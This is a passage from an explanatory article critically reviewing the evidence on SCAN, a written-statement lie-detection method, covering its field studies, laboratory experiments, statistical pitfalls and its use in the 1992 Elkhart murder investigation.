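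Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke reached a similar result in Belgium. In the first of the two studies in *SCAN as an investigative tool*, the raters' results did not show that SCAN could detect deception. The researchers wondered whether the raters were finding different things in the same statements, so they tested this in the second study. The raters in that study showed little agreement in identifying the criteria.

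Disagreement between analysts could therefore explain the poor accuracy, but the criteria might also have nothing to do with lying. In that case, even analysts who agreed perfectly would do no better than chance. To find out, researchers had to get raters to agree and then see whether accuracy improved.

### Agreement after two hours of training

The 2016 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues makes it possible to compare analysts' findings. It used 234 statements, half of them true, and four raters who didn't know which were which. One rater, presumably Bogaard herself, had taken the three-day SCAN course. She trained the other three, her research assistants, in two hours. They used Sapir's manual and six pages from Vrij's book, went through the twelve criteria one by one with examples, then analysed two one-page practice statements and discussed their answers.

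The raters scored each statement on every criterion. Signs of truth received 0, 1 or 2 points and signs of deception 0, −1 or −2, depending on how strongly they were present. The trained rater scored all the statements and each assistant scored about 80, so every statement had two sets of scores.

Agreement was high. Kappa averaged 0.77 for the true statements and 0.78 for the invented ones, and no criterion fell below 0.60. When the researchers counted only whether a criterion was present or absent, the raters agreed 91% of the time on average and 80% on the criterion they agreed on least. Bogaard and colleagues concluded that two hours of training were enough to score these criteria reliably.

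So people can count the criteria consistently once someone has decided what counts, but here the researchers had to decide. For example, they chose to score every change of language as a sign of deceit, which removed the question Anna and Tom had disagreed on over "my bike" and "the bicycle".

The researchers also chose the criteria in advance and combined them by adding up scores, with the same range of points for each criterion, so the kappas measure agreement only on which criteria were present. In ordinary use, analysts choose and weigh the criteria themselves. Verschuere notes that users apply different criteria, and Goormans (2024), in *SCANning for truth*, describes practitioners using incomplete, personal versions of the method.

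The Dutch cases suggest that analysts favour the same dozen of the 29 criteria. If two analysts each picked twelve at random, they would have only about five in common. Any difference in their choices adds to their disagreements about which criteria are present in a statement.

The high kappas are also limited because the researchers always compared an assistant's scores with those of the person who had taught her. They therefore measured how well the assistants had learned one reading of SCAN. Another teacher might train another group equally well in a different reading, and raters would then agree within each group while the two groups disagreed.

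The raters also scored whole statements rather than particular passages. If one rater saw missing information in "later on" and the other in "after a while", three paragraphs further down, they counted as agreeing. This doesn't affect a total score, but it matters a lot to an interviewer who wants to know which part of the day to ask about. The kappas are therefore of little use for judging SCAN as a source of questions.

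With 91% agreement on twelve criteria, two raters disagree on about one criterion per statement on average. One disagreement has little effect on a total of many scores. But an analyst who is free to choose what matters can base her verdict on a single mark, such as the crossed-out "guard" in the bicycle claim.

The list, the scale and the training may not explain the whole difference between the 2016 kappas and the low agreement in the Dutch police cases, because the texts also differed. The students each wrote about a page, around 260 words, on a single bad experience. Statements in a sexual abuse case may be longer and cover more than one event, which gives two readers more to disagree about. A fairer comparison would give the same statements to two groups of raters, one using the fixed scheme and the other using SCAN as LSI teaches it.

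Bogaard and colleagues standardised the scoring because they saw no other way to control for SCAN's low reliability. LSI's supporters could reasonably object that a scored checklist is not SCAN. In that case, the checklist's high kappas are no evidence that SCAN is reliable, and the poor agreement in the Dutch and Belgian studies stands. Anyone who does count the checklist as SCAN would also have to accept that its scores separated true statements from invented ones no better than chance, even though the raters agreed. Disagreement between analysts therefore can't be the whole reason for SCAN's poor results.

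## The field studies cited in SCAN's favour

Two studies of statements from real cases gave SCAN much better results, 84% correct in one and 78% in the other. Police officers who believe in the method trust such studies over experiments because, as Bogaard told ProPublica, they think making up a story in a laboratory is very different from giving a statement as a suspect in a real crime. They have a point, since a suspect has much more to lose than a student. But experimenters know which statements are false because they asked for the lies. In a field study somebody has to find out who lied, and the accuracy figure depends on how well they do it.

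### Thirty suspects and a polygraph examiner

Driscoll (1994), in *Validity Assessment of Written Statements From Suspects in Criminal Investigations*, analysed 30 statements that 25 men and five women had volunteered just before a polygraph test. All the statements came from one polygraph examiner. According to Vrij, the suspects had to write down everything they felt would prove they were telling the truth. SCAN investigators normally make a more neutral request, asking for everything that happened. A suspect told to prove his honesty is probably more likely to include a direct denial.

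The statements fell into two groups, which Bogaard and colleagues call "apparently accurate" (11 statements) and "doubtful" (19). Neither they nor Vrij says who sorted the statements or on what evidence, and Driscoll acknowledged that the truth was uncertain in every case. The polygraph examiner's opinion may well have influenced the sorting. If it did, the study measured how often SCAN agrees with an examiner who could have read the statement before the test.

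Vrij also found no information about who applied SCAN and could only assume that there was just one coder. A coder who knew how the statements had been sorted could have matched the sorting without relying on the criteria.

SCAN agreed with the sorting on 8 of the 11 accurate statements (73%) and 18 of the 19 doubtful ones (95%), or 26 of 30 overall (87%). The commonly cited 84% appears to be the average of the two rates, which gives the groups equal weight. On that measure, a coder who called every statement deceptive would score 50%.

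If the verdicts had nothing to do with the sorting, a match at least this close would come up about once in 4,500 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The verdicts and the sorting could have matched because both reflected the truth, or because some feature of the statements made both the coder and whoever sorted them suspicious.

That feature may well have been whether the suspect directly denied the allegation, which was the best single predictor. Vrij reports that this criterion alone correctly classified 77% of the truth tellers and 88% of the liars, an average of about 83%. Those percentages can't be exact shares of 11 and 19 people, so they must have some other basis. If they are roughly right, the rest of SCAN added almost nothing to checking whether the suspect had written "I did not do it", which an examiner can do without SCAN training.

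Driscoll thought SCAN reasonably accurate and compared it favourably with the polygraph, but he was more cautious than many people who cite him. He was troubled that SCAN had cast suspicion on three of the 11 apparently honest suspects. With only 11 people in that group, the true rate of false suspicion could be anywhere from about 6% to 61%. He advised against acting on the analysis of a statement alone, and he wanted clearer definitions of the criteria and a better scoring system.

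### Twenty-seven statements for the Home Office

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Smith (2001) evaluated SCAN for the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which wanted to know whether the country's police should use it. Unlike Driscoll's study, hers included a comparison with people who did not use SCAN.

Police officers had already classified her 27 statements as truthful, false or undecided, using confessions and supporting evidence. Five groups then judged the statements. Three were SCAN-trained officers with minimal, moderate or extensive experience of the method. The other two, experienced detectives and new recruits, relied on their own judgement.

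The trained groups judged 78% of the statements correctly. According to Vrij, they recognised at least 80% of the truths and 75% of the lies. The experienced detectives did about as well without SCAN, with no statistically significant difference. Smith found no clear evidence that SCAN significantly improved an experienced investigator's ability to tell truth from deceit in a written statement. She also urged caution before any "widespread introduction" of the method, in a passage that Vrij quotes.

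She did think SCAN could be useful early in an investigation, though she wanted the police to first understand the right conditions for using it and the legal consequences. Used that way, SCAN produces questions and leads, but her comparison tested only its verdicts, so it offers no direct evidence about the leads.

A score of 78% is unusually high for either kind of reader. The 2016 interrogation review by the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (HIG) puts unaided lie detection in real police interviews at 65% at best. Those judges weren't working from written statements, so the comparison is rough. Even so, detectives without SCAN training most likely scored this well because the statements were easy to sort.

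The trained officers' reasons also fit poorly with their results. Three criteria (direct denials, missing information and changes of tense) distinguished the statements classified as true from those classified as false in the direction SCAN predicts. But the officers relied most on pronouns, lack of conviction or memory, and changes in language. If those features did not separate the two groups of statements, something else must explain the officers' success. They may have read the statements much as the other detectives did and then looked for SCAN criteria to support their conclusions.

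Direct denial did well in both studies, the best record of any criterion. The 2016 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues could not test it, because nobody had accused the students of anything and so they had nothing to deny. SCAN's largest laboratory test therefore left out its most promising criterion, which is a fair point in the method's defence. But one promising criterion would not justify a three-day course, since a short memo to detectives could explain it.

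The 78% is hard to interpret. Vrij notes that the SCAN users could call a statement inconclusive, and an analyst can raise her score by declining to judge the hard ones. If she skips seven of 27 statements and gets 16 of the other 20 right, 80% of her verdicts are correct, but she has correctly judged only 59% of the statements. The police had also left three of the 27 undecided, so those had no right answer. Bogaard and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the analysis included them.

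### Armistead's defence of further research

The most thorough criticism of the Home Office study came from Timothy Armistead, who works at an investigation firm in California and thought the study had been used too quickly against SCAN. He reanalysed the raw data and, in *Detecting deception in written statements* (2011), faulted both the design and the statistics. He argued that the way Smith had combined her data led to an incomplete and problematic interpretation. He also thought that earlier reviewers had partly misunderstood her findings and the study's weaknesses.

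One of Armistead's objections was that Smith compared officers who already had SCAN training with officers who did not, instead of deciding at random who would take the course. The groups may therefore have differed before anyone learned SCAN. Armistead wanted future studies to control for officers' length of service, education, verbal intelligence, number of written statements taken and ability to detect lies before the training.

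Without that last control, the comparison can't show whether the course helped. Suppose the trained officers and the experienced detectives both score 78%. The officers might have scored 70% without the course, in which case it added eight points, or 82%, in which case it made them worse. Testing the same officers before and after the course, alongside a second group that took no course, would distinguish between these possibilities.

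The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. One statement out of 27 is almost four percentage points, so an improvement of five points would mean one or two more correct verdicts per officer. Smith's phrase "no clear evidence" of improvement leaves open the possibility of a gain that small.

Armistead concluded that the data justified more research on SCAN, which is a much weaker claim than that they showed SCAN works. A year later, Armistead's *The detection of deception by linguistic means* (2012) discussed unresolved problems in the wider research on language and lying, including how useful that research was to police analysts. His call for more research was reasonable when so few studies existed, but later experiments have gone against SCAN.

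Even with better groups and better statistics, the police might have labelled some statements wrongly. An analyst who judged every statement correctly would then be marked wrong wherever the police had made a mistake. If the police relied on how suspicious a statement sounded, even a poor analyst could score well by doing the same.

### How a coin gets to 94%

In the bicycle example, a coin toss looked accurate because investigators pressed only the people accused on the basis of its result. When a case has two suspects, the same process can also make a coin toss look like a good way to identify honest people.

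Suppose the police investigate 100 burglaries. Each has two suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty, and both write statements denying the crime. An analyst tosses a coin to choose which one to call deceptive and calls the other truthful. The detectives, who believe in her method, question only the suspect she called deceptive.

In 50 cases the coin flip correctly identifies the burglar, and 30 of those 50 burglars confess under questioning. Each confession shows that the burglar lied and that the other suspect told the truth, so the coin flip is right about both statements.

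In the other 50 cases, the coin toss points to the innocent suspect. He has nothing to confess, and the detectives have stopped investigating the burglar. They discover the mistake in only two cases, when the stolen goods turn up in the burglar's flat.

| What happens | Cases | Statements with a known answer | Coin right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin picks the burglar, who confesses | 30 | 60 | 60 |
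| Coin picks the burglar, who does not confess | 20 | 0 | – |
| Coin picks the innocent suspect, and the stolen goods turn up | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Coin picks the innocent suspect, and nothing more comes to light | 48 | 0 | – |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 60 |

A researcher now goes through the files and keeps only the solved cases. These contain 64 statements, and the analyst judged 60 of them (94%) correctly. She recognised 30 of the 32 lies and 30 of the 32 truths. Across all 200 statements she was right 100 times, but the researcher left out the 136 statements from unsolved cases.

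False confessions would improve her record. If five of the innocent suspects gave in and confessed to burglary, the files would gain ten more statements, all of them apparently confirming her verdicts. She would then appear to be right about 70 of 74, or 95%.

The high score comes entirely from how the detectives follow up the verdicts. If they questioned both suspects equally hard, and 60% of the burglars confessed whichever way the coin fell, 60 cases would be solved. The coin would have been right in about 30 of them, or 50%.

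Bogaard and colleagues raise this problem for both field studies, because SCAN verdicts may have influenced the original investigations and so affected which confessions and evidence the police obtained. In the Home Office study, Smith measured the accuracy of officers who assessed the statements after the police had classified them, so their verdicts could not have produced the confessions. The problem would arise if an earlier SCAN analysis had guided the detectives on the case.

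A milder version can occur even if nobody on the case had heard of SCAN. A detective reads a statement, finds something odd in it and questions the writer until he confesses. A more convincing liar arouses no suspicion and is let go. So the proven lies in the files are mostly ones that sounded odd to a detective, and any experienced reader will recognise many of them. This could explain why Smith's detectives did so well without SCAN, though her study can't confirm it.

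It also means her comparison may not have been entirely fair to SCAN. If the labels partly reflect detectives' instincts, other detectives have an advantage in matching them. An analyst who used SCAN to catch a lie the police had missed would be marked wrong. The Home Office study is therefore weak evidence either for or against SCAN.

A field study could avoid most of these problems in either of two ways, but Driscoll and Smith used neither. Investigators could follow up every statement with the same effort, whatever the analyst had said about it. Or researchers could use only cases settled by evidence, such as camera footage, that the police would have obtained however the statement sounded. They would then give the statements to analysts who didn't know the outcome.

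In its reply to ProPublica, LSI said that its students had used SCAN to solve hundreds of thousands of cases, and that each solution rested on physical evidence that SCAN had helped to find, on the suspect's "freely given confession", or on both. This defence has the same weakness as the coin's record, because the analyst with the coin could say the same about her 30 confessions.

### The survey behind "above 95%"

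On its website, LSI attributes its highest validity figure, "above 95%", to a "validation survey conducted in a U.S. governmental agency". LSI says the survey compared SCAN with other methods but doesn't name them. No report of the survey has surfaced. It was not among the six validity studies that Bogaard and colleagues found in 2016, and Sapir had told Bogaard at the course in Ghent that he would not publish his data.

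The American government's own reviewers don't seem to have had supporting evidence either. HIG's parent agencies use SCAN, and its 2016 review names the FBI, the CIA and Army intelligence as users, so the reviewers were unusually well placed to hear of a successful government test. Yet the review, as ProPublica quotes it, says that agencies widely use SCAN "in spite of a lack of supporting research", and it calls the studies commonly cited in the method's favour scientifically flawed. An agency could have kept a survey secret even from the reviewers, but in that case LSI is asking its customers to trust a result they can't examine.

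The word "survey" doesn't make clear whether the agency checked SCAN's verdicts against known facts or asked investigators how often SCAN had been right. If it asked investigators, the figure would reflect only the mistakes they had noticed, and the detectives in the burglary example noticed only two of their analyst's 50 mistakes.

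## What happened when SCAN was tested on statements known to be true or false

The main weakness of the field studies is that researchers could not be sure which statements were true. Experimenters avoid this problem by asking some people to lie. Psychologists have published at least six such experiments on SCAN or parts of it. Five gave the method no support overall, and one, from South Korea, found a difference in its favour.

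### Two staged thefts

In *Language of Deceit* (1996), Porter and Yuille report recruiting 60 people for a supposed study of "security effectiveness". Porter's 1994 thesis on the same experiment, *The language of deceit*, identifies them as undergraduates. Some committed a theft, on the pretext of testing a new security guard, and others did a similar but innocent task. Each then gave an interviewer one of four accounts: a true alibi, a partly false account, a completely false alibi or a true confession. Both honest and dishonest participants could earn money by convincing the interviewer.

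The researchers checked transcripts of these accounts for 18 possible clues to lying. Only three distinguished true accounts from deceptive ones: the amount of detail, the coherence of the story, and admissions of a lack of memory. Liars gave much less detail than truth tellers, although they used as many words. All three clues came from Statement Validity Analysis, the longer court procedure that includes CBCA. The clues that Bogaard and colleagues identify as coming from SCAN, which were the use of pronouns, the structure of the statement, and "unnecessary connectors" such as "later on", did not differ significantly between true and deceptive accounts.

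The experiment is only weak evidence against SCAN as a whole, because it tested only three criteria and the participants answered an interviewer instead of writing a pure version.

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2012), in *Does the truth come out in the writing?*, came closer to Sapir's procedure. Their 61 participants wrote down what they had just been doing. Snook (2013) describes the set-up in *Science BEAT*, a column for Canadian police officers. One group had done only innocent things and told the truth. The other two had also committed a mock theft. The outright liars lied about everything, while the concealment liars lied only about the theft. The experimenters asked everyone to describe a 30-minute period in as much detail as possible and told them not to change anything they wrote, which resembles SCAN's ban on crossing out.

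Six trained coders who did not know the purpose of the study looked for 13 SCAN criteria and eight RM criteria. The SCAN totals did not separate the truth tellers from either group of liars, and neither did any single criterion. SCAN's accuracy was between 50% and 60%. RM separated the truth tellers from both groups of liars, and it classified about 71% of the statements correctly in the comparison of truth tellers with outright liars.

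SCAN could not pick out the concealment liars, even though they hid one thing in an otherwise true story and Vrij suggested that SCAN is aimed at people who do this.

The groups had only about 20 people each, though, so a comparison of two groups involved about 40 statements. With that few, flipping a coin could easily give a score anywhere from 35% to 65%, so a score of 50% to 60% could come from a method that is useless or slightly useful. The coders also reached 80% agreement on only about half of the criteria. Snook thought this limited how far the results could be trusted, and he called for other scientists to repeat the study.

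### Trained officers against untrained readers

In most of the experiments, researchers scored the statements on a list of criteria. In the first of the two studies in *SCAN as an investigative tool*, Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke instead had SCAN-trained police officers use the method to judge whether four statements about traffic accidents were true. Other police officers and a group of students judged the same statements without SCAN.

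The SCAN-trained officers were right 68% of the time on average, the other officers 72% and the students 65%. The two groups of officers did not differ significantly. The comparison groups' similar scores suggest that the statements were fairly easy to judge and that SCAN training did not improve accuracy. Without those groups, the 68% would have looked like modest support for SCAN.

This is the only one of the six experiments in which people trained in SCAN used it as a detective would, but unfortunately it tested just four statements. Recruiting more officers would not have helped, because they would all have read the same four. If three happened to be easy to judge and the fourth was misleading, every group would score around 75%, whatever method it used. So the experiment shows that SCAN did not help with these four statements, but provides little evidence about how it would do with others.

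### A result in SCAN's favour

A Korean experiment with a more favourable result is not among the six published validity studies that Bogaard and colleagues counted in 2016. Lee and Jo (2010), in *Empirical Validation of SCAN with Experimentally Derived Eyewitness Statements*, randomly assigned 90 students to three groups of 30. Two groups watched a silent one-minute security recording of a real car theft, in which two men arrive on a motorcycle and one of them drives away in a parked car. One group described the theft truthfully and the other deliberately described it wrongly. The third group watched a film of landscapes and animals, then wrote as if they had witnessed a car theft.

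Two graduate students checked the statements for the 13 criteria that Smith had used in the Home Office study. All 13 were worded as signs of deception, and a statement got one point for each sign it contained. The true statements averaged 3.03 points, the false descriptions of the theft 4.17, and the statements by students who had seen no theft 4.10. Both differences from the true statements were statistically significant, and the overall difference remained when Lee and Jo controlled for statement length.

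The gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, larger than CBCA's average of 0.55 for adults. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the best cut-off would sort about 67% of the statements correctly if half were false. SCAN has not done this well in any other experiment.

But much of the gap may come from the task. Two criteria, information out of sequence and unimportant information, account for nearly half of the gap. The truth tellers had only a one-minute film to describe, while the students who had seen no theft had to invent a scene around the theft. One of them explained that he had wanted to go to a gaming café with friends after class but went home because he had no money, and the raters counted this as unimportant information. An honest witness to a real theft might well mention where they were going or coming from too. When Bogaard and colleagues compared true and invented stories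 set in the writers' own lives, irrelevant or out-of-order information appeared in 21% of the true stories and 22% of the invented ones.

Lee and Jo's figures for structure contradict Sapir's rule. The truth tellers spent 82% of their statements on the theft itself, compared with 65% and 59% in the two false groups. Sapir's standard is 50%, so the liars came closer to it. This did not lower SCAN's score in the experiment, because Lee and Jo counted a statement as unbalanced only if the main event took up less than a third of it.

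The groups also differed on missing pronouns, but 22 of the 30 true statements left pronouns out. Korean writers often leave out the subject of a sentence, and Lee and Jo point out that Korean schools teach children not to keep repeating "I". An analyst who treated missing pronouns as suspicious would suspect most honest Korean witnesses.

Lee and Jo concluded that SCAN can distinguish true from false witness statements, but they thought a difference of about one point was too small for practical lie detection. They suggested asking witnesses about the marked passages instead of using the score to decide whether a statement is true.

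### Two stories from each student

The largest experiment grew out of one that Bogaard, Meijer and Vrij published in 2014. They tested whether lies are easier to detect when the people writing statements first read a detailed example. Each participant wrote one true and one invented account of a negative event. Bogaard and colleagues report that CBCA and RM scores differed between true and invented accounts, but SCAN scores did not. Reading the example led participants to give more information but did not make any of the three methods more accurate.

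For the 2016 experiment, the researchers combined the 32 participants who had not seen an example with 85 new ones. Each of the 117 students wrote two accounts in random order, one of a real financial, emotional or physical setback from recent months and one of an invented setback. They had up to five minutes to think of the two events and as long as they liked to write about a page on each. The invented event had to be realistic but not based on anything that had happened to the student, friends or family. Because everyone wrote both kinds of account, a student's wordiness or carelessness affected the true and invented accounts equally.

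The researchers then added up the raters' points for 11 criteria (all but denial of allegations). Under SCAN, a higher total indicates a more truthful statement. The true stories averaged 5.33 points and the invented ones 5.15. If SCAN scores were unrelated to truth, a gap at least that large would occur in 44% of experiments like this one.

The study was large enough to rule out a big difference, though not a small one. Its results are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 0.6 points in the direction SCAN predicts to about 0.3 points in the opposite direction. Even at 0.6 points, which is about 0.3 standard deviations, the best cut-off would sort only about 56% of the statements correctly.

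The students' true and invented stories differed in ways that a reader could find but that SCAN's criteria did not detect. In the part of the data that researchers had scored with CBCA and RM, those two methods did separate the true stories from the invented ones.

### From 62% to 51%

Adding up the points gives every criterion the same weight, but some may deserve more than others. Bogaard and colleagues therefore also used a discriminant function to choose the weights. The function correctly classified 59% of the true statements and 65% of the invented ones, or about 145 of all 234 (62%).

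That looks better than chance, but the researchers tested the weights on the same statements they had used to set them. Suppose the insurer searches its hundred bicycle claims, half of them false, for anything the liars have in common. It finds that 30 of the 50 liars posted their claims on a Monday, compared with 20 of the 50 honest claimants. A clerk who rejects every Monday claim and accepts the rest will judge 60 of these hundred correctly. She will judge only about 50 of the next hundred correctly, because the day of the week has nothing to do with lying.

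A formula with eleven criteria can fit many such chance patterns. If the raters had given every statement eleven random numbers instead of SCAN scores, the best formula would have classified about 59% of the 234 statements correctly. The SCAN scores accounted for 7.2% of the variation between true and invented statements, and random numbers would have accounted for 4.7% on average.

Cross-validation removes this advantage by testing the formula on statements that had no influence on its weights. Usually, a computer leaves out one statement, calculates the weights from the other 233, classifies the missing one, and repeats this for every statement. When cross-validated, the formula correctly classified 53% of the true statements and 49.6% of the invented ones. That is about 120 of the 234 statements, or 51%, while flipping a coin would get an average of 117 right.

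The 62% does not really measure SCAN's accuracy, because the formula could reverse Sapir's reading of a criterion whenever that improved the fit, and it did so for five of the eleven. For example, SCAN treats properly introducing people as a sign of truthfulness, but the formula treated it as a sign of lying. The students had done this in 87% of their invented stories and 77% of their true ones.

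### When a knife becomes a blade

One criterion, change in language, differed in the direction SCAN predicts. The raters found such a change, such as "knife" turning into "blade", in 29 of the 117 invented stories (25%) and 14 of the 117 true ones (12%). CBCA and RM have no such criterion, so Bogaard and colleagues thought it worth further research.

How much a change in language would tell an investigator depends on the base rate. The table applies the two percentages to 1,000 statements.

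| | Half of the statements are false | A fifth of the statements are false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements with a change | 124 | 50 |
| True statements with a change | 60 | 96 |
| Chance that a statement with a change is false | 67% | 34% |
| Chance that a statement without a change is false | 46% | 18% |

If half of the statements are false, a change raises the chance of a lie from 50% to 67%. If only a fifth are false, it raises the chance from 20% to 34%, so about two thirds of the people suspected because of a change are honest. The absence of a change means very little in either case, because three quarters of the invented stories didn't have one. An analyst who used this criterion alone in the experiment would have judged 56% of the statements correctly and missed 88 of the 117 lies.

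Even these figures are uncertain because they come from only 43 stories with a change. If half of the statements are false, the chance that one with a change is a lie could be anywhere from about 54% to 79%.

The difference could also be luck. The researchers tested ten criteria separately, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. To allow for this, they accepted only results that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The figure for change in language is about 1.3% when calculated from the coefficient and standard error they printed, slightly over the limit, although their comparison of the average scores was under it. If none of the ten criteria had anything to do with lying, at least one would reach 1.3% in about one experiment out of eight.

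The best way to find out is to repeat the experiment with new participants and raters, and nobody appears to have published such a replication. In an appendix, Bogaard and colleagues analysed the 85 new participants separately and found the difference again. But those 85 were most of the original 117, and the research team was the same, so this mainly shows that the result did not depend on the other 32.

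Other studies had mixed results. Driscoll found changes in language mainly in the statements he classed as doubtful, though he could not be sure that those were false. Snook reports that no SCAN criterion helped tell true statements from false ones in the experiment by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher. In Korea, by contrast, Lee and Jo found changes in more of the true statements (25 of 30) than of those by students who had seen no theft (18 of 30), though they also found them in 27 of the 30 statements that misdescribed the theft. They thought the truth tellers had changed their words to be more precise, for instance by starting with "one person" and later writing "the driver" or "the thief".

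The Korean raters also found changes in 83% of the true statements, compared with 12% in Maastricht. Some of that gap may come from the subject, since a story about two thieves and a car gives a writer many chances to vary the nouns. The two teams probably also differed on how large a change must be to count. Until researchers agree on that, investigators can't apply either team's percentages to the statements they assess.

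The Maastricht result doesn't quite test Sapir's own rule either, because the raters also counted changes he might consider justified. A good definition of a justified change might make the criterion more accurate by excluding innocent changes, or it might exclude just as many of the changes liars make.

### Students' stories and suspects' lies

People who use SCAN object that students who make up stories for course credit are nothing like suspects who lie to the police. Bogaard and colleagues reply that SCAN is based on the assumption that liars and truth tellers use language differently, with no assumptions about why or when. If the differences exist, they should also appear in a laboratory.

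Sapir doesn't restrict SCAN's criteria to serious crimes or frightened writers, and police, insurance firms and social services all use the method. Someone who says the criteria work only when a suspect has a lot to lose is defending a narrower method than the one LSI sells, and would have to show where its limits are.

The laboratory results alone can't rule out that the criteria work in police investigations. The pressure of an investigation could create differences between true and false statements that don't appear when students write them. For example, a student has little reason to worry over the wording of an invented story, while a guilty suspect may rewrite the same sentence several times.

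The pressure could also make SCAN less accurate. An innocent suspect who is afraid of not being believed may choose every word carefully, add "I think" to avoid a mistake, and explain things nobody asked about. SCAN counts hedging and extra explanations as signs of deception. Vrij makes a similar point about nervous behaviour, which truth tellers also show when they know someone is scrutinising them. The objection therefore justifies testing SCAN on real suspects, but it does not mean that better results are likely.

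Apart from the stakes, the lies in the Maastricht experiment differed from a suspect's in how much had to be invented. The students had to make up a whole event, whereas a suspect can describe a real day and change one hour of it. According to Lee and Jo, SCAN assumes that at least 90% of a liar's statement is true. This is a good reason not to rely on the Maastricht experiment alone. But the concealment liars in Nahari, Vrij and Fisher's study mixed truth with lies, and SCAN failed with them too.

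Police analysts also choose and weigh the criteria themselves instead of filling in a scored checklist. Only the Belgian experiment with four statements gave trained officers this freedom, and they did no better than their untrained colleagues.

Researchers who study facial expressions have dealt with the same objection by studying lies with very high stakes. Vrij describes a Canadian study of 52 people who appealed on television for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted half of them of murdering that relative. The researchers classified 69% of the appeals correctly from the faces, far below the 95% that the psychologist Paul Ekman had claimed for his own method, which includes reading facial expressions. Nobody has published a comparable study of SCAN, although police files must contain written statements from many cases that DNA or camera footage later settled. Porter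 had already stressed in 1994 that researchers needed to find out whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory.

Verschuere writes that some defenders respond to the experiments by redefining SCAN as a way of marking "hot spots" in a statement, which may or may not be signs of lying. That makes the method harder to refute, because a hot spot in an honest statement no longer counts as a mistake. None of the six experiments tested whether asking about hot spots produces more information than a careful reading would.

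### A small literature that has stopped growing

The experiments by Porter and Yuille, by Lee and Jo, by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, and by Bogaard and colleagues in 2016 had 328 participants in total, almost all of them university students. Vrij co-authored three of the six experiments, which came from overlapping teams and used similar methods. Bogaard and colleagues warn that the earlier studies were too small to support conclusions about individual criteria.

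These experiments were too small to rule out a slight benefit, or a larger one for some untested kind of analyst or statement. Their results fit poorly with LSI's figure of "above 95%". A method that accurate should have stood out even in the smaller experiments. It would be right on about 38 of 40 statements, while the accuracy Snook reports for SCAN corresponds to between 20 and 24.

Little new evidence on SCAN's accuracy has appeared since 2016. Verschuere concluded in 2024 that SCAN consistently performed at chance level in the better studies, relying on the 2016 experiment and a 2021 publication by Bogaard and others. Goormans and two colleagues surveyed 35 practitioners and 13 scholars about SCAN, also in 2024, but did not test its accuracy. No new controlled test appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

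Broader research on verbal lie detection gives little reason to expect that a better list of signs would make SCAN work. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) write in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that researchers agree nobody has demonstrated a simple verbal cue to deception that people can detect. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but no better at recognising lies.

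## What a SCAN verdict does to an investigation

Detectives use a SCAN verdict when deciding which suspect to press and whose home to search, so a wrong verdict can affect a case even though juries seldom hear about it. The best-documented example is the 1992 investigation in Elkhart, Indiana.

### Ricky Joyner's answers

On 2 March 1992 Sandra Hernandez, who was 25 and worked for a door manufacturer in Elkhart, went to dinner with a co-worker, Ricky Joyner. No one saw her alive after that night. Joyner said he had taken her home after dinner and a film. The police gave him a nine-page questionnaire, in which they asked him to write down what he had done that day from beginning to end.

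ProPublica printed parts of his answer, which starts "Went ot work". He continued, "Went home toke shower got dress pick Sandra up", and wrote that he later took her home, stopped at a bar and spent the night with "a grilfriend". He wrote "No" when asked whether he had caused Hernandez to go missing, and "Yes" when asked how he felt now that he had completed the form.

Steve Rezutko, the detective who judged these answers deceptive, gave several reasons. Joyner had left out "I" and written "a girlfriend" instead of "my girlfriend". His handwriting was larger and more spread out in the last two lines of the answer than in the seven before them. When asked why the police should believe him, Joyner had written "I have nothing to hide", and Rezutko objected that this was not the same as saying he did not lie.

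All of this fits an innocent man as well as a guilty one. Joyner left out "I" when he wrote about going to work as well as about Hernandez, so the omission doesn't single out any part of the day. Many people write like this when a form asks them to list what they did. "A girlfriend" is the accurate phrase for a man with more than one, and the police could check the alibi. Handwriting size isn't among the twelve usual criteria, and people may write larger because they are tired or have space left.

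Joyner also seems to have had trouble with the form. He had not finished high school, and he answered "Yes" to a question about how he felt. He left the past-tense endings off "dress" and "pick", so an analyst could accuse him of slipping into the present tense just as Hernandez enters the story. Someone still learning English could look deceptive in more ways. They may cross out misspellings or replace a word when they remember a better one. They may also drop "I" because their first language allows it, as most of the truthful Korean students did in Lee and Jo's experiment.

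Joyner's lawyer questioned Rezutko under oath in 1994 and asked whether a person's ability to read English could affect the results. Rezutko said he had struggled with the same questions during his training. He compared SCAN to two and two making four all over the world, and added, "Why it is I have no idea." He called his training "not great". He had taken two courses, including a week-long one taught by the method's inventor, and had done perhaps 40 or 50 analyses.

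### Two suspects and one search

The police already suspected Joyner before the SCAN analysis. He had spent the evening with Hernandez, witnesses noticed new scratches on his face the next day, and he had a criminal record. The police said a polygraph test had also indicated deception. Two juries convicted Joyner and he may be guilty, so the case does not prove that the SCAN verdict was wrong. But it shows how differently the police treated two suspects after calling one deceptive and the other truthful.

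The other suspect was a married co-worker who had been seeing Hernandez and had spent the night with her two nights before she disappeared. Prosecutors said his wife could vouch that he was at home on the evening in question. The police said they had found him truthful after a polygraph and the written test. According to ProPublica, which investigated the case with the South Bend Tribune, the police apparently never searched his home or vehicle. That gave them much less chance of finding evidence against him than against Joyner, though it doesn't make him guilty.

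Two SCAN verdicts should hardly have affected that decision. Suppose one of two suspects is guilty and lying, the other is innocent and telling the truth, and detectives consider either equally likely to be the guilty one. In the 2016 experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, the cross-validated formula classified 49.6% of the invented statements as invented, but also 47% of the true ones. At those rates, if SCAN labels one suspect deceptive and the other truthful, the probability that the first is guilty rises from 50% to about 53%, and even that increase may be due to chance.

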